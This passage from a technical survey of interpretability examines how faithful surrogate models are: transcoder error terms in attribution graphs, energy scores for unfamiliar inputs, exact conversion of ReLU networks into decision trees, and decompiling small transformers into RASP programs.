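If replacement models do fail on unfamiliar text, people may still be able to notice. Ameisen and colleagues explain a network's output with an *attribution graph*, which shows how the tokens of one prompt activate features, and how those features activate others and lead to the output. A replacement model that predicts a different token would be a poor basis for such a graph, so they first correct it. They run the original network on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP layer's output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as a constant, called an *error term*. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

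The correction works for one prompt only. In the earlier example, the source computes x² and the surrogate computes x − 1/6. At x = 1, the source outputs 1 and the surrogate 5/6, so the error term is 1/6. Adding it gives the corrected surrogate x, which matches the source at x = 1 but has a slope of 1 there, while the source has a slope of 2. At x = 1.1, the source outputs 1.21 and the corrected surrogate 1.1, and at x = 2 they output 4 and 2.

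Fixed attention also limits the corrected model. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the earlier mention. The graph for this prompt shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. If a change to the prompt made the model attend elsewhere, the corrected model could not reproduce that change in attention.

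Error terms may also explain the 98.7% agreement in the memory study. Mao and colleagues add them to their replacement models when they trace circuits, but it is unclear whether they did so in the agreement test. If they did, near-perfect agreement would follow automatically, and rounding could account for the few mismatches.

An error term is still useful because it shows where the transcoder has missed something. In the graph, it influences other nodes but has no inputs, so an explanation traced back to it stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features rather than starting at error terms. For one prompt about patent examiners, that share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones.

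A more unusual prompt was a request for a program to steal passwords, with its letters scrambled and randomly capitalised. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. They attribute this to the prompt being so unlike ordinary text. This is some of the most direct evidence about a transcoder on unfamiliar text, but it is a single example.

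Small error terms don't guarantee that the corrected model will respond correctly to changes. Larger transcoders reconstructed the 18-layer model's activations better, but when Ameisen and colleagues altered the activations, the largest transcoders reproduced the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and their size less accurately. The researchers suspect that the fixed scaling factors cause the errors in size. The graphs still have some predictive value. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original network.

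### Warning signs

Unfamiliar inputs also tend to activate more features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied a small version of GPT-2 trained on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, using sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. The researchers added typing errors to new stories. The number of different features active over a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had an error. The reconstruction error often but not always rose as well.

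They combine both signs in an *energy score*:

energy = (reconstruction error) / (typical reconstruction error) + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. The second term gives rare features more weight. With an activation of 1, a feature active on 1% of examples adds about 4.6, and one active on half of them adds nothing.

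The average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had errors, an increase of about 8%. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The score can therefore identify a large batch of unusual text, but it is less reliable for a single mildly unusual prompt. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, but Suresh and colleagues did not test whether it predicts disagreement between a network and its replacement model.

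Some transcoders, including several that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, keep the number of active features fixed, so this number can't indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input can change only which features are active. Suresh and colleagues avoided autoencoders with a fixed number of active features for this reason.

A replacement model can also give a high probability to the wrong token when its reconstruction error is low. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the reconstruction misses it by a distance of 1, so the normalised squared error is only 1%. The network is choosing between two tokens, and the first leads by 5 logits. Moving the activation by 1 in the most sensitive direction reduces this lead by 10. If the reconstruction error lies in that direction, the second token leads by 5 instead. The network gives the first token a probability of 99.3%, while the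 replacement model gives that probability to the second. An error of the same size in a direction that doesn't affect the output would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the reconstruction error can't distinguish the two cases.

The replacement model's confidence does not help here, since it is computed from the same faulty activation. Measuring a transcoder's reconstruction error on a new prompt requires the original MLP layer's output. Someone who can run the original network that far can usually run it to the end and compare the two models' predictions directly.

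## Surrogates translated from the network's own weights

An analyst who has a network's weights can build a surrogate without fitting it to samples, by rewriting the network's calculation in a more readable form, as in rewriting 2(x + 3) as 2x + 6. An exact rewrite gives the same output as the network for every input, so the two can't diverge when the inputs change. But the exact rewrite is usually far too long to read, and the methods for shortening it rely on samples.

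### From a ReLU network to a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) converts a network into a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one pattern of on and off units.

Take the earlier network that computes 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 12). It has two hidden units, so there are at most four patterns:

| Is x above 0? | Is x above 12? | Formula in the leaf |
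|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2x |
| Yes | Yes | 2x − 2(x − 12) = 24 |
| No | Yes | Impossible |

At x = 20 the answer to both questions is yes, so the tree outputs 24, as the network does. Unlike a surrogate fitted to data between 0 and 10, this tree shows where the output levels off, because the 12 is one of the constants stored in the network.

With two features, the boundaries are lines that can cross, so all four patterns may be possible. In a deeper network, the tests for the second layer depend on which units in the first layer are on. The analyst multiplies out the weights along each branch so that every test still applies to the original inputs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree gives the same output as the network for every input.

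Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Removing unreachable leaves from the full tree cut their number from 16 to five without changing any output. Above x = 1, the tree's formula is 3.47x − 2.83, which shows that the network would output about 32 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

### Too many regions to read

Every extra unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. When the network has few input features, no input can reach many of these branches. With two features, 64 units in one layer can divide the inputs into at most 2,081 regions, but with ten features the limit is about 184 billion. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that even counting a network's regions is computationally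 hard.

The individual tests are also hard to read. A lender's tree might check whether 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt + 0.2 × rent exceeds some number, rather than whether income exceeds 40,000. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its exact trees are about as complex as the networks, and summarises the trees with importance scores for each feature.

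Keeping only the leaves that the training data reach shrinks the tree. Aytekin suggests this for applications that can treat all other inputs as invalid, and Monke and colleagues' algorithm builds only the branches that lead to those leaves. They extrapolate that it would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier algorithm would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

This shortcut makes the tree depend on the data again. In the example above, data between 0 and 10 reach only the leaf 2x, so the shortened tree is just the formula 2x. At x = 20 it outputs 40 instead of 24, the same error a fitted linear surrogate makes.

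Unlike a fitted surrogate, the weights still show that the formula 2x holds for every x from 0 to 12, although the data end at 10. An analyst can store this range with the leaf and compute a new leaf whenever an input falls outside it. Monke and colleagues note that their trees can grow in this way. The tree then stays exact for every input it receives, but someone who reads it beforehand can't see what the missing leaves will contain.

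### Translating a transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite small transformers as computer programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In their version, D-RASP, a program starts with the token and the position number at each place in the text, and has four main operations:

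- *Select* scores how well each earlier position matches the current one.
- *Aggregate* converts the scores into shares of attention and averages a variable over the positions.
- An *element-wise operation* transforms the values at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- *Project* converts a variable into scores for the next token.

A three-line program can find the most frequent letter. Given "o b r o" between a start marker and an end marker, it averages the tokens at all six positions with equal weight, so "o" gets 2/6 and each other token gets 1/6. The program uses these shares as scores, so it predicts "o".

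The exact translation is possible because a transformer's components add their outputs to a running total. The input to an attention head is therefore a sum, such as token information plus position information. Multiplying two of these sums gives four products (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each becomes a separate select line. The program also has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads.

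Layer normalisation complicates the translation because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. If a constant can replace that standard deviation, layer normalisation becomes linear and the analyst can merge it into the neighbouring weights. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the program gives the same output as the transformer for every input.

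The resulting program can be very long. A transformer with one layer of four attention heads becomes 56 lines, but one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616. Each of the first three layers multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 2,000. Each of the four heads in the last layer can then compare any of the 2,000 variables with any other, which together takes 16 million lines.

### Shortening the program

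Huang and colleagues shorten the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection in the transformer. They train the gates to keep the output close to the original while using as few connections as possible, and they replace each removed input with a constant. They work in stages, starting with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program.

They then try to replace the remaining operations with simple ones from a prepared list, such as "look one position back" or "find the same token". The simple operations replaced about a third of the select and project operations and a fifth of the MLP operations. Where no simple operation fits, a person has to interpret the learned numbers.

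Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every scored position. If they differ on one number in a sorted list, the whole list is a mismatch.

For the most frequent letter, the programs of 56 lines and 16 million lines both shrank to the same three lines.

### Which transformers became short programs

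Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they selected the model that did best on long inputs. The table counts a model as successful on long inputs if it was right on at least 90% of those with 101 to 150 tokens:

| Type of task | Success on long inputs | Number of tasks | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|
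| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks included sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a list without repeated items. The three unsuccessful ones were copying strings with many repetitions, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones.

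The model had to list the tokens that could come next in a *formal language*, which is a set of strings that follow a rule. One language consisted of correctly nested brackets at most four deep. Its program averages the tokens so far, much like the hand-designed solution to Friedman and colleagues' bracket task. After a start marker, two opening brackets and a closing one, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing ones by 1/4, which equals the share of the single start marker, so exactly one bracket is open. The program therefore allows another bracket of either kind but not the end of the string.

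The five languages without a short program are harder to explain, since their models were right on every long test input. One is the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. In all five cases, making layer normalisation linear changed the model's predictions too much. The perfect score may be misleading for one of the five, because other researchers had found that transformers struggle with that language on specially chosen strings, which the test didn't include.

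The link between short programs and success on long inputs also has exceptions in the other direction. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues retrained one model with ten different random seeds. On a task with three interleaved sequences, two of the ten models were translated into short programs, although none of the ten succeeded on long inputs. On a copying task, all ten succeeded on long inputs, but only seven were translated into short programs.

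### The lengths used to judge the match

Huang and colleagues shortened the programs using inputs of up to 150 tokens, and measured the match on random inputs in the same range. The transformer was trained on at most 50 tokens, so lengths from 51 to 150 were new to it but not to the program. Because the programs were fitted and evaluated on essentially the same distribution, the 90% match doesn't measure fidelity after a shift. It does show that one short program can imitate a transformer both at its training lengths and at lengths up to three times as long.

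The full program needs no data if layer normalisation is exactly linear. In practice, Huang and colleagues fit the constants for layer normalisation on the same samples they use for pruning, so even the full program depends on data. If the standard deviation is about 2 on all the samples, the program will always divide by 2. On an unusual input with a standard deviation of 4, its values will be twice as large as the transformer's. Pruning adds to the risk, because a connection that hardly matters on the samples may matter on other inputs.

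The 90% threshold also allows systematic errors. If test lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 150 tokens, a program could match the transformer on every input of up to 135 tokens, fail on every longer one, and still pass.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the pruning with a narrower range of samples, using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. The six models they took were at least 99.4% accurate on these inputs but did badly on long ones. Three of the six now passed the 90% test on short inputs, but the simplified versions no longer matched the models on longer ones, even though the method had access to the weights. Because all six models fail on long inputs, the experiment does not show whether a program found on short inputs would keep matching a model that succeeds on long ones.

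Random samples can also miss rare inputs of a familiar length. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers. Depending on its starting weights, a model either needed both attention layers or worked equally well without the second. All the models sorted random lists perfectly at the training length, but only those that used both layers succeeded on longer lists. The others also failed on runs of consecutive numbers, even short ones.

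A correct sorting program would match both kinds of model on almost any random list of 16 numbers, but it would wrongly predict the output of one kind on consecutive numbers. Huang and colleagues' samples would probably have exposed this particular fault, because their lists drew on 150 numbers and could be up to 150 long, so the longest lists contained nearly all of them.

### How far this answers the sceptical evidence

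The short programs are compatible with the results of Friedman and colleagues, whose simplified transformers diverged from the originals on unfamiliar structures. Friedman and colleagues fitted their simplifications to the training distribution and then changed the inputs, while Huang and colleagues included the long inputs when they shortened the programs. A short description of a transformer may exist even if a method that sees only familiar inputs fails to find it.

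Success also seems to depend as much on the transformer as on the method. A transformer that has learned a general rule for copying does the same thing at every length, so a short program can describe it. Huang and colleagues saved versions of one model as it learned to copy lists. One version was 99.9% accurate on short inputs but only 81% accurate on the longest, and no short program matched it. The fully trained model was 99% accurate on the longest inputs, and a short program matched it.

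This limits the method's use for predicting failures, because it works best on networks that don't fail. Treating an unsuccessful translation as a warning would help only partly, since it would have raised false alarms for at least some of the five formal languages and missed the three models that passed on short inputs but failed on long ones.

The exact program could still help an analyst look for such failures. If layer normalisation is linear, any disagreement between the short program and the network must come from something the analyst removed or simplified. The analyst can therefore search for inputs on which those changes have a large effect, instead of relying on random samples to include such inputs.

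All these transformers were small, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that language models may instead contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are a possible example, since the program for copying lists without repetition works the same way as they do.
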